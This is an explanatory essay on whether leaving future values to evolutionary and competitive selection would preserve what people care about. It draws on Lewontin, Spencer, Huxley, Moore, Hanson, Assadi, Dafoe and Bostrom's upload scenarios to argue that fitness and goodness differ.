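# Evolutionary selection and the values of the long-run future

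## What does it mean to leave future values to evolutionary selection?

Evolutionary selection is the process by which variants that copy or spread themselves faster come to make up more of a population. Biologists developed the idea to explain plants and animals, but it applies to anything that varies and leaves copies, such as a religion that wins converts, a firm whose methods its rivals imitate, or a computer program that users duplicate. It also applies to values, which people pass on to children, pupils and neighbours. Other things being equal, a value that makes its holders more numerous or more powerful will have more holders later. If this continues for long enough and nobody intervenes, the values that guide the far future may be the ones that spread best. Leaving future values to selection means letting that happen. Philosophers, economists and researchers on long-term risk disagree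 about how likely this outcome is and whether it would be bad.

### How selection works

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ from one another (variation). These differences lead them to survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness). Offspring resemble their parents in fitness (inheritance). While all three hold, the make-up of the population changes.

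These conditions require very little. Lewontin pointed out that offspring can resemble their parents because of genes or culture. Selection doesn't require scarcity either: two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than they can use still undergo selection if one strain divides sooner than the other. A group can therefore be comfortable and growing while its share of the population steadily shrinks.

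"Fitness" here means how well a variant spreads in a given environment, so a variant can have an advantage in one environment and lose it in another. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary molecules doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes.

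The arithmetic is short. A type's new share of the population is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of the whole population:

p′ = p × W / M

Here p is the type's present share, W its fitness, M the average fitness and p′ its share one period later. This is the step-by-step form of the replicator equation, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002). For small changes it becomes dp/dt = p(W − M)/M, a version that Taylor and Jonker published in 1978. A type gains share when its fitness is above average and loses share when its fitness is below average, even if it is doing well in absolute terms.

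Suppose one person in a million belongs to a type that grows 1% a year faster than everybody else. The ratio of that type to the rest then grows by a factor of 1.01 every year. The type makes up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, so the ratio has to grow about a millionfold. Solving 1.01ⁿ = 1,000,000 gives n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01), or about 1,390 years. If the advantage is 1% a day, it takes about 1,390 days, which is under four years.

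| Share of the population | Advantage of 1% a year | Advantage of 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 694 years | 1.9 years |
| 1% | 927 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 1,168 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 1,388 years | 3.8 years |
| 90% | 1,609 years | 4.4 years |
| 99% | 1,850 years | 5.1 years |

Halfway through the time it takes to reach half the population, the type is still only one in a thousand, and an observer could easily miss it. Rarity at the start also matters less than one might expect. A type that starts out a thousand times more common, at one in a thousand, still needs about 694 years to reach half.

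The example assumes that the advantage lasts for fourteen centuries, which is a long time. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi thinks this is one reason why competition looks weak at present, because technology changes so fast that no set of institutions has time to spread across the world before the conditions that suited it are gone. If technological change slowed or stopped, there would be time for this again. The daily version of the example doesn't require the advantage to last as long, but it does require something that reproduces far faster than people do. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi suggests digital minds, which are minds that run as computer programs. Their owners could copy them at will and perhaps edit them directly, so their generations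 could be extremely short.

Assuming a constant advantage is also a simplification, because a type's fitness often depends on what everyone else is doing. The type that spreads better then need not take over completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the Hawk-Dove game, in which two individuals contest a resource worth V. Hawks fight until one is hurt, at a cost C that exceeds V, while doves retreat. Hawks do well among doves and badly among other hawks, so the stable outcome is a mixture in which hawkish behaviour has a frequency of V/C. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Under the replicator equation, the share of cooperators falls in every period until almost nobody cooperates, and everyone ends up with less than universal cooperation would have given them.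 Selection can therefore lower a population's average fitness.

### Genes, culture and things that people can copy

Values evolve mostly through culture. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, defines culture as any information that individuals learn socially, including beliefs, attitudes, norms and institutional rules. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) lists desires and values among the traits that depend on social learning. Cultural evolution is the idea that changes in this socially learned information form an evolutionary process alongside the genetic one.

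Human genes pass only from parents to children, but cultural traits can also come from teachers, peers, books or the internet. Mesoudi notes that learning from peers produces faster change than learning from parents. A value can therefore spread even if it leads its holders to have fewer children, as celibacy does when a celibate religious order keeps recruiting. People also prefer to copy those with prestige, and they often conform to the majority. The taste for prestige can escalate, and Mesoudi's example is the enormous mansion, a cultural counterpart of the peacock's tail.

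A norm can become common in at least two ways. Its holders may out-reproduce or overpower other people, or other people may adopt it. Religions grow through births and conversions, firms through expansion and imitation, and states through conquest and through neighbours who adopt their institutions to keep up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how the second way turns into the first: once one group has an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to the fitter group.

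In principle, selection can act on whole firms or states. Lewontin showed that his three conditions still make sense if "population" replaces "individual", but he complained that biologists accepted selection on units other than the individual with almost no direct evidence. Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. In the fungus *Aspergillus*, an abnormal kind of particle inside the cell multiplies at the expense of the normal kind, but a fungus that contains only the abnormal kind dies. Something similar presumably happens when a habit that gets people promoted ruins the company. The question of which values selection favours is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the units being selected, such as people, firms or states.

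Researchers disagree about whether culture evolves or merely changes. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a shift in the distribution of cultural traits is not enough to show evolution, because whether it counts as evolution depends on the mechanisms behind it. Buskes (2013) discusses two common objections to the idea that culture evolves. The first is that people pass on what they have acquired during their lives, which does not happen in genetic inheritance. The second is that people guide cultural variation, whereas mutation has no aim. Buskes accepts these differences but holds that cultural evolution is still essentially Darwinian. According to Mesoudi, researchers also disagree about how far cultural traits persist because people copy them faithfully and keep the ones that perform well, and how far because human minds repeatedly reshape them towards the same familiar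 forms.

The objection from guided variation bears most on the long-run future, because people who design their institutions on purpose may already be choosing where things go. This seems only half right, since careful design doesn't settle whether an institution will spread. A government can draft a law with great care, and the law can still vanish because countries that have it lose ground to countries that don't. The worry about leaving values to selection is about which values spread.

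### A future that almost nobody would have chosen

Assadi calls the result an *evolutionary future*, one in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. In such a future, the world's development differs persistently and significantly from the course that the actors who were dominant before the competition began would have picked if they could.

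In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi says that he means choice in advance, because the inhabitants of almost any future will probably think it a reasonable way for things to be. Agents who had come to love nothing but work, for example, might well endorse a world full of agents like themselves. If approval after the fact were enough, a future could pass the test because competition had changed the values of those judging it.

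Such a future is not bad by definition, since an unguided process could by luck lead to an excellent outcome and a deliberate choice could lead to a lasting dictatorship. Assadi separates the definition from the question of whether such a future would be good or bad, so that someone can think an evolutionary future is likely without having decided that question.

He also excludes three cases. A compromise among the powerful that leaves nobody fully satisfied still counts as a chosen future, provided that it falls within the range of bargains they could have struck. Extinction is excluded even when a failure to cooperate causes it, because the term covers only uncontrolled competition that continues. Competition that somebody set up on purpose is excluded too, so businesses may compete for customers and politicians for votes in a world that is, overall, following a chosen course. To count,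 competition must emerge from uncoordinated actions that serve no coherent purpose. This distinction could be hard to apply in practice. A legislature might create a market deliberately and find a century later that it can't change the rules without driving capital abroad, so that nobody controls the competition any longer.

Assadi describes two broad ways of getting there. Competition might settle into a stable pattern that lasts indefinitely, most plausibly after technology has stopped advancing. Or competition might change what the actors themselves value. The latter is the more awkward for anyone who hopes to sort things out later, since even if the survivors do eventually halt the competition and choose, they will choose with values that competition has already altered. (Only a world government, strong coordination among many actors or a strong advantage of defence over attack could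 prevent all this, in his view.)

Assadi's historical case is the rise of agriculture. Farming extracts more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. Farmers fought foragers over land, and the larger side tended to win. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived as a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced. Jared Diamond called the transition the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across continents, so they could not have kept the world as it was, whatever each band preferred.

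Assadi calls the territorial account a plausible interpretation of the evidence, not an established fact, and he concedes in the interview that we have no written complaints from early farmers. The claim that most people would have refused farming is inferred from early farmers' poorer health. If farming was in fact the better life, the process would still have been unchosen, but it would have led to something people might have chosen. Even so, the case makes it hard to deny that competition can spread a way of life across the planet through its effect on population size and fighting strength, whether or not it is pleasant for the people who live it.

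### When an unchosen future would be a catastrophe

*Value erosion*, a term from Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020), refers to an evolutionary future that turns out very badly. Developers racing to build a dangerous technology have a reason to cut corners on safety, because safety work slows them down. Dafoe observes that intense competition likewise gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice anything else people care about that trades off against competitive performance. His possible present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In the long run, he suggests, competition could multiply "forms of life" (including countries, companies and autonomous AIs) that lock in bad values.

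Assadi connects this with *existential risk* and adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Value erosion can count under the second half of this definition, which covers any future that falls drastically and permanently short of what was possible, even if nobody dies out and the future still has some value.

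Assadi argues that a process that selects for fitness could miss most of the value available in the future. The range of possible futures is enormous, so the best could be many times better than a merely good one. Fitness and desirability may be correlated, but they are different properties, and it would be strange to assume without argument that the correlation is perfect. The argument depends heavily on the size of the gap between the best futures and good ones. Someone who thinks a decent future captures most of what matters can accept that fitness and desirability differ and still not see a catastrophe. Assadi himself claims only that value erosion may plausibly be an existential risk.

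### What there is to decide

The worry predates these terms. In *Evolved Preferences*, a short message to the Extropians mailing list, the economist Hanson (1997) first supposed that we would find a rich and powerful civilisation of people like us glorious, because its members would share our values and we could expect to approve of their decisions. He then asked, "will our future descendants want what we want?", and considered that selection might change the distribution of values instead. Drawing on two economic models of how preferences evolve, he guessed at a future of very patient, risk-averse beings who reproduce asexually, unlike the impatient young risk-takers of science fiction.

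Hanson asks what selection would produce, and models and evidence can answer that at least roughly. He does not say whether his patient successors would be a disappointment. That is a separate question about what is good, and no replicator equation can settle it, because the equation's fitness term does not measure how good an outcome is.

Success could mean that some line of descendants continues to exist (the survival criterion) or that particular valued traits continue, such as consciousness, love or fairness (the trait criterion). A group can meet the first criterion without meeting the second. The foragers who took up farming did well by the survival criterion, since some of their descendants are alive today. But their way of life disappeared almost everywhere, and whether that was a loss by the trait criterion depends on which parts of it were worth keeping.

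## Is what survives better for having survived?

A value's survival is sometimes evidence in its favour, but only weak evidence. Farming replaced foraging, and someone might conclude that foraging was worse and that whatever replaces our own values will also deserve to. Nobody would then need to worry about an evolutionary future, because selection would produce the best values. But "better" does not mean "fitter", and fitter variants are not always better. Anyone who wants something to last does have to pay attention to selection, though that doesn't settle what is worth wanting.

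### Spencer and Huxley

People usually attribute this idea to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". In *Social Statics* he wrote of people too weak to live that "they die, and it is best they should die". The historian Richard Hofstadter used the line against him in 1944. *The Demon Spencer* (2009), a post on Evolving Thoughts, points out that Hofstadter left out what comes next, where Spencer adds that human sympathy makes the process less severe and that this is as it should be. A reader replied that the quoted line still contains an "ought", because Spencer thought the strong should survive in the long run. The reader has a point, but the allowance for sympathy is a bigger problem for the doctrine. If it is right for sympathy to save people who would otherwise have died, Spencer was already using some standard other than survival.

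The usual name for his position, "social Darwinism", is not much help. O'Connell and Ruse, in *Social Darwinism*, trace the term to an 1877 discussion of landholding in Ireland, and say its reputation became so bad that people applied it only to their opponents. Robert Bannister, a historian they cite, doubts that it ever referred to a single doctrine.

Spencer's fuller theory was gentler than his reputation, since he thought evolution leads towards peace. The philosopher G. E. Moore quotes the central passage in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Spencer held that ethics studies the form that conduct takes in the last stages of its evolution. He thought that as growing numbers force the highest type of creature to live among its fellows, industry replaces fighting. Conduct then gains "ethical sanction" to the extent that it involves cooperation and mutual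 aid and doesn't require people to injure one another.

The biologist T. H. Huxley had spent decades defending Darwin, so his 1893 Oxford lecture on evolution surprised people. Seth wrote that year in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* that the lecture's conclusion sounded like a recantation. Spencer and the critic Leslie Stephen attacked the lecture in print.

In *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but he argued that immoral feelings had too, so the thief and the murderer "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He thought that knowing how both evolved gives us no new reason to prefer one to the other. He made the same point about beauty. Biologists may one day explain how our sense of it evolved, but their explanation won't make anything look more or less beautiful.

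He also thought the word "fittest" had misled people because it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae, and if it grew hotter, the Thames valley might suit only tropical jungle creatures. In an 1890 letter, which appears in *Jungle versus Garden*, he complained that replacing "natural selection" with "survival of fittest" had done much harm, and he cited parasites as a case where selection may lead to degradation.

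Huxley concluded in a lecture that a society makes moral progress by combating the struggle for existence, with the aim of making as many people as possible fit to survive. In an earlier essay, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited*, he said that society differs from nature in having a moral object, so the ethical person tries to limit the struggle.

Huxley's point about the word "fittest" would hold even if good people always won. His further claim, that virtue is in all respects opposed to what succeeds in the struggle, is much harder to defend. Groups whose members help one another can beat groups whose members don't, and Spencer had treated mutual aid as a mark of highly evolved conduct. How often virtue helps in the struggle is an empirical question and presumably depends on the environment, as Huxley's example of the lichens would suggest.

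### Moore's open question

Moore tried to prove what Huxley had asserted, with an argument that works against any definition of goodness. Applied to fitness, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that "good" simply means "fitter".
2. Then the question "this variant is fitter, but is it good?" is empty, just as "this man is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is empty.
3. But the question isn't empty. Someone can know exactly what "fitter" means, know that a variant is fitter, and still sensibly wonder whether it is good.
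4. So "good" does not mean "fitter".

The same steps work with "more evolved" or "pleasant" in place of "fitter". Moore wrote in *Principia Ethica* that, whatever definition anyone offers, "it may be always asked, with significance" whether the thing it describes is itself good. He concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can analyse, least of all in non-moral terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he held that anyone who denied this committed "the naturalistic fallacy".

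Moore's four-step argument is about meaning, so it doesn't rule out that goodness and fitness are one property under two names, as a defender of fitness could claim. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, and people had to discover that water is H₂O, yet both words name the same stuff. But chemists had evidence about water, and Moore complained that Spencer offered nothing comparable. Spencer argued at length that some kinds of conduct are more evolved, then claimed to have shown that they are ethically better.

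Moore thought that Spencer more often treated pleasure as the good and evolution as a guide to getting it. On that view, more evolved conduct is better if it produces more life and if life is pleasant on balance. Moore showed that these two conditions aren't enough. Suppose that one population has a million people with 100 units of pleasure each, and another has ten million people with 1 unit each. The larger population has more life, and its lives are also pleasant on balance, but it contains a tenth of the pleasure. If pleasure is the good, the smaller population is better, and conduct that led to the larger one would be a mistake, however evolved it was.

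Moore allowed that someone could link evolution to goodness without committing a fallacy. They could hold that evolution has in fact brought progress, or that more evolved things usually happen to be better, so that being more evolved is a sign of being better. Moore thought neither view would help much in deciding what to do. To know that evolution has brought progress, people must first judge by ordinary ethical argument which of its results are valuable. Even then, they can't assume that every change along the way was an improvement. Once they have worked out what is good, they hardly need evolution as a sign of it.

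Moore also criticized the racial theories of his day. Colonists supposed that their survival at the expense of Native Americans showed that they were the higher race. Moore said it showed only that "we can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

### A plague that wins

A single clear exception refutes the claim that fitter variants are always better as a matter of fact, rather than by definition. Bostrom (2004) gives one in *The Future of Human Evolution*. If a plague killed all mammals, the pathogens would have proved fitter than the mammals, but the outcome would not be good. Bostrom admits that few people would openly say that the fitter deserve the world's resources. He suspects that some people are still influenced by related ideas, such as deference to the natural order or the belief that might makes right.

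A plague that kills its human hosts could live on in birds, which answers the objection that it would soon die out and so isn't very fit. A more promising objection is that the principle was only meant for competition between people or cultures, but this gives up the original idea. If a culture's victory can be good when a germ's can't, then what matters is something about cultures, such as containing people who think and feel, rather than winning itself. A culture could also win in a way that destroyed what matters about it.

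A more cautious position, which Bostrom calls the Panglossian view, starts from the fact that evolution has gone well so far. It has led from simple replicators to minds, language and reason, and cultural and technological change have since made lives longer and people far more productive. The Panglossian concludes that we have good grounds to expect more of the same. Moore would have found no fallacy here, since the Panglossian separately judges that these results are good.

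Bostrom replies that the record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, before it produces anyone who could wonder about its origins. Anyone who did wonder would still live on one of the planets where life survived, and would look back on a long history of success. We would see the same history whether success was nearly certain or extremely rare, so we can learn little from it about which is true. Bostrom grants that a close study of the details of evolutionary history might overcome this problem.

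Bostrom's argument seems weaker when applied to the gains of the last few centuries, because people could have wondered about evolution without long lives or high incomes. His other objection matters more here. Even if a past trend was close to inevitable, nothing guarantees that it will continue. He argues for agnosticism and doesn't predict that things will go badly, but agnosticism is enough to undermine the advice to relax and let selection run.

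### Hanson's conditional claim

In *Neo Social Darwinism*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson tries to save part of this tradition with a claim he considers especially defensible. He argues that if you want to promote some X long after you die, then for most X you will have to promote some Y now. Y must either last until then or lead to other things, Z, that do, and Y or Z must then tend to promote X. Natural selection is our main account of which things change, what they tend to promote, and why you want X in the first place, so it can help you work out how to promote X.

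Suppose a woman wants people in a thousand years to look after wild places. She could found a religious order that teaches this, and the order could influence laws and habits that outlast it. Her plan fails if the order stops recruiting, or if it drops the teaching to recruit faster. She has to consider both what will spread and whether it will still serve her aim once it has spread.

Hanson considers some ways around the claim. A person could try to live for a very long time, build durable objects or arrange long-term contracts, but he thinks these currently have little influence over long periods. Founding a movement or a religion might work, and he counts that as part of cultural evolution. His general advice is to guess where evolution is heading and look for ways to shift its direction. A common method is to promote the evolution of more people like oneself, since they are the most likely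 to want the same things later.

Hanson expected readers to raise the naturalistic fallacy, and answered that it is no more a criticism of social Darwinism than of any other concrete claim about where moral value lies. According to a reply, apparently Hanson's own, under the post on Overcoming Bias, Moore's argument counts against "morality is C" for any specific C. People who want the greatest happiness of the greatest number don't need to show that this is what "good" means, and on the reply's account social Darwinists don't need to show it about evolution either.

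This is a fair reading of Moore, who used the same argument against people who define goodness as pleasure. But it only puts people who value fitness for its own sake in the same position as everyone else, who must give reasons for their view. A utilitarian can point out that pain is bad for whoever feels it, and most people will agree. Someone who says that fitness is good in itself has to explain why it was good that the plague bacterium spread so successfully.

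Several commenters raised a different objection, that predicting a practice will win doesn't give anyone a reason to want it. One compared the argument to that of an economist who recommends price controls because they are popular and will probably be adopted. People discuss the future partly to avoid things that would otherwise happen. If a policy makes its supporters less competitive, that counts against it only if the result is a worse world.

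Hanson apparently replied that the words "for most X that you want to promote" are the normative argument, because they say that for most things you want, this is how to get them. On that reading, his claim holds, but so does the objection. The critics are right that the argument gives no one a reason to want one X over another, though Hanson's conditional, strictly read, doesn't claim to. It is advice about means, which people could follow just as easily whether they admire or detest most of what selection produces.

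Hanson blurs this distinction a little. He says that people are bad at telling very important means from ultimate ends, so for those who adopt his approach "evolving well will seem a lot like an ultimate end". One commenter answered that people don't bother to make the distinction because it rarely affects their decisions. It would affect a decision whenever a group could spread faster by giving up what it set out to preserve. The founder of the religious order will refuse to drop the teaching if she remembers why she founded the order, but she'll drop it if she has come to care about the order's growth for its own sake. Hanson is predicting how people will feel, which doesn't show that they would be right.

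The same distinction matters for the worst policies linked to social Darwinism. Hanson says that an evolutionary analysis doesn't obviously support war, racism or genocide, because aggressors invite retaliation and their victims might have made better allies. He adds that he can't guarantee it never will. But people who care about not committing genocide already have a reason not to commit it, even if an analysis one day suggested it would help their descendants spread.

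Some readers doubted that anyone can usefully predict the far future, and thought it made more sense to care about the next generation or two. Hanson answered that they had offered no proof of this. He also concedes that few people care much about what happens after they die, except as it affects their children and grandchildren. His claim is conditional, so it offers little to people without long-range aims.

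### Is fitness evidence of moral truth?

Hanson's post also says that it makes much less sense to call morals independent of evolution now that we see each culture's morals as products of cultural evolution. One commenter objected that this confuses a moral theory with the process by which people arrive at it. A moral realist, who thinks that moral truths hold whatever anybody believes, can say that these truths are as independent of evolution as physics is, even though people learn both through an evolving culture. A further comment on Overcoming Bias concluded from this that "fitness is evidence of good morality, just as it is evidence of good physics."

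A belief's spread is evidence for it only if the belief was more likely to spread if true than if false. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(spread if true) / P(spread if false)

Suppose you think a belief is as likely to be true as false, and then learn that it has spread. If true beliefs of that kind are four times as likely to spread as false ones, the odds that it is true become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If true and false ones are equally likely to spread, the odds stay even.

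Physics plausibly passes this test, at least where people act on it. An army that aims its cannon by a false theory of motion will miss. Similar cases are hard to find in ethics. Suppose slavery really is wrong. If a country accepts this truth, its economy may change, or more people may be willing to fight for it. But these effects come from people believing that slavery is wrong, so they would have been the same if the belief had been false.

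Philosophers have developed this difficulty into *evolutionary debunking arguments*. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain them with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any grounds for holding it. In a debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. The premises are that selection did much to shape our values and that it does not track moral truth, and the conclusion is that our values are unjustified.

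Some of these arguments target all moral values. Joyce holds that our values come from an innate capacity that evolved to foster cooperation, and that we can therefore explain why people hold them without mentioning moral truths. According to Dale and Saad, Sharon Street argued in 2006 that we have no reason to think knowing such truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so values shaped by selection would be extremely unlikely to match them. Other arguments target particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for instance, argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence.

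If Street is right, the mere fact that a value survived selection is not evidence that it is true. It isn't evidence that the value is false either, just as a pill that made people believe baobabs grow in Australia would not make that belief false.

Success and goodness probably do go together in many cases. Fair dealing makes cooperation easier, for example, and groups that cooperate tend to prosper. But we know this is a case of something good succeeding only because we have judged for ourselves that cooperation is good, and its survival adds little to that judgement. A commenter on Hanson's post proposed looking for what the long-lived religions have in common and adopting that. The survival of those shared norms suggests that societies can live by them in many different conditions, which is useful to know. It doesn't show that the norms are good, since societies have also lived with slavery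 in many different conditions.

The claim that surviving values are better is more plausible when a value spreads because people have thought about it. Suppose that many people in different countries hear the arguments for and against slavery and change their minds to oppose it. If people are at all good at judging moral arguments, the change is some evidence that the new view is right. The same value spreading through conquest or large families would not provide this evidence. Even sincere changes of mind are weaker evidence than they seem, since people also copy prestigious people and go along with the majority.

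Street instead rejected moral truths that are independent of our attitudes and adopted *constructivism*, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual attitudes. If evolution had given us different attitudes, the moral facts would have been correspondingly different. On this view, we need not worry that evolution has misled us about morality, just as we don't worry that it has misled us about etiquette, which we also take to depend on our attitudes.

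Constructivism doesn't rank the survivors' attitudes above the ones they replaced. Moral facts would follow whatever attitudes selection leaves behind, but each group's values would be correct by its own standards. People alive today would still have to judge a possible future by their own attitudes, and could condemn it even if its inhabitants were perfectly content.

Debunking arguments don't support present values over future ones either. Earlier selection helped to shape the values of everyone now alive, so an argument that the values that win in the future have no special claim to moral truth applies to ours as well. Dale and Saad, who are asking which values to give AI systems, point out that if the most ambitious arguments, those against all moral values, were right, we couldn't even make a reasonable guess at the correct ones. Aiming at "whatever the true moral theory says" wouldn't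 help, because choosing that aim is itself a moral judgement and so is open to the same argument. They regard these arguments as arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to abandon so many beliefs at once. Someone who gives up only egoism or retribution because of a narrower argument can still use their remaining values to prefer one future over another, without first asking which will win.

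## How could selection remove the things we value?

Selection could remove consciousness, love or play from the world if agents that lacked them did the same work with fewer resources, and this could happen even while the economy kept growing. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes two scenarios of this kind. They illustrate why he doubts the Panglossian view that evolution will continue to produce good results, as it has so far.

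He sets aside sudden catastrophes, such as asteroids and engineered plagues, as well as futures in which life becomes simpler. In his scenarios, life grows more complex and capable, but the things people care about still disappear.

### Minds that buy in their thinking

Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario begins with uploading. Technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software maps the neurons and their connections, and a computer then runs the mind. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers gradually learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and to connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more of the other parts, so they earn more, and standards spread.

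Uploads then start to pay for mental work they used to do themselves. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and manages its life. Bostrom compares uploads that prefer to do their own thinking to people who knit their own cardigans. These uploads are less efficient, and the others outcompete them over time. In the end, single modules and vast colonies of modules may be the only entities able to make a living, with no human-like minds among them.

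In this story, uploads could stop being conscious without any of them deciding to. Each purchase saves money, and the buyer may be glad of every one, but at the end there may be nobody left to benefit. Bostrom points out that we don't usually think a company has feelings beyond those of the people in it, and that we close companies without remorse when they serve nobody. A world of modules could be richer and cleverer than ours and contain only things that, like companies, have no feelings of their own. He calls it, in a sense, "an uninhabited society". He doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

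Outsourcing mental functions might stop being an advantage long before a mind disappeared. Firms face a similar choice, and they keep a lot of work in-house because writing contracts and coordinating suppliers costs money. Bostrom acknowledges that a mathematics module might have to fit one particular language module, and both of them one particular executive module, so that the most efficient bundle would be about the size of a human mind. The colonies of modules might also be conscious, in which case the society would still have inhabitants, though very strange ones. Nobody can currently settle whether outsourcing would stop in time or whether the colonies would be conscious. Bostrom's argument requires only that we can't be confident of either, which seems right, but he gives no way of estimating how likely the scenario is.

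### Work without end

In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers remain conscious but rarely or never do anything for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that much of the meaning in human life comes from things like humour, dancing, friendship, parenting, sport and philosophy. People enjoy these things because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If drab, repetitive work succeeds best in some future environment, selection will favour agents who no longer enjoy them.

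A small difference in habits could be enough to remove things we value. Suppose that a day of computer time costs an upload what it earns in eight hours. One upload works for eight hours, plays for two and breaks even. An equally skilled upload works all ten hours and saves two hours' pay each day. After four days it can afford to start a copy, which then supports itself and saves for copies of its own. As the copies multiply, they compete for the same jobs, and wages fall. Once eight hours' pay no longer covers a day's computer time, the first upload has to give up some of its play or shut down, even though it is as hardworking and skilled as before.

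The example assumes that play doesn't make anyone better at their job, which Hanson disputes. It also assumes that wages are close to the cost of staying alive. Wages in rich countries are far above that level, but Bostrom thinks this is temporary.

### Why present conditions may not last

A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. Hardly any men do this, because most people want sex and family life and have no great desire for descendants in the abstract. Many couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom calls this an *evolutionary disequilibrium*, meaning that human dispositions don't maximise reproduction in today's environment. If technology and society stayed as they are, he thinks people would probably evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong aversion to birth control. Culture might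 raise birth rates sooner than genetic evolution would. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control and whose women have nine children on average.

Biology also limits how fast people can reproduce. Even a couple who want an enormous family can have only about one child a year, and each child takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult. Bostrom thinks the number of uploads could double in days or less. Children raised in high-fertility sects can also grow up and leave, whereas a copy of someone who wants many copies starts out wanting them too.

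Average income can rise only while output grows faster than population, as it has for roughly two centuries. According to *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, births had to equal deaths in the long run in most societies before about 1800. These societies were in a Malthusian condition, in which population grows until average income falls to subsistence. Uploading could bring that condition back very quickly. If an upload economy doubled every month while the number of uploads doubled every week, then after thirty days output would have doubled, but there would be nearly twenty times as many uploads, and average income would have fallen to about a tenth of its former level. Bostrom adds that a welfare programme that promised every upload a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

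Settling space would postpone the problem without solving it. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years settlers can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. If each region of space holds about the same amount of matter, the resources in that sphere grow in proportion to t³, and new resources arrive at a rate proportional to t². This is polynomial growth, and in percentage terms it keeps slowing down:

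growth rate = 3t² / t³ = 3 / t

The resources within reach grow by 1% a year after 300 years, by 0.1% after 3,000 years and by 0.01% after 30,000 years, whereas exponential growth continues at the same percentage rate. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000, a population growing at 1% a year would become about 21,000 times larger, while the resources would become eight times larger. Slower exponential growth would still overtake the growth in resources, but later.

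Hanson makes a similar calculation in *This is the Dream Time*, a post on Overcoming Bias. If income merely doubled every century, in a million years it would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰, and our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. He concludes that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it. One reader objected that whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it causes trouble. That could work within one ruler's territory, but a neighbour who allowed unlimited copying might overtake that ruler, so Bostrom's remedy involves global coordination.

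The rapid version of the argument also requires uploading to be possible. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. He added that having a capability doesn't mean using it. Without uploads, a return to Malthusian conditions would depend on high-fertility groups keeping their children's loyalty for many generations, which is much less certain.

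### Would play and art survive as signals?

Disequilibrium can't explain all of our apparently useless behaviour, since our ancestors in the Pleistocene already did much of it. One evolutionary explanation is *costly signalling*. Only a fit peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, so a peahen that prefers such tails tends to get a fit mate. A good joke or a fine dance might likewise advertise a quick mind or a healthy body. If future agents also need to prove their worth to one another, play and art might survive as ways to do so.

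Bostrom gives several reasons not to count on this. Many natural displays serve to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without mates. Uploads might have easier ways to prove their abilities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits, and an auditor who could inspect an upload's mind might certify its abilities without any singing or dancing. Even a display that requires sacrifice may have no value in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying huge amounts of their own wealth, and gang violence can also be a form of display.

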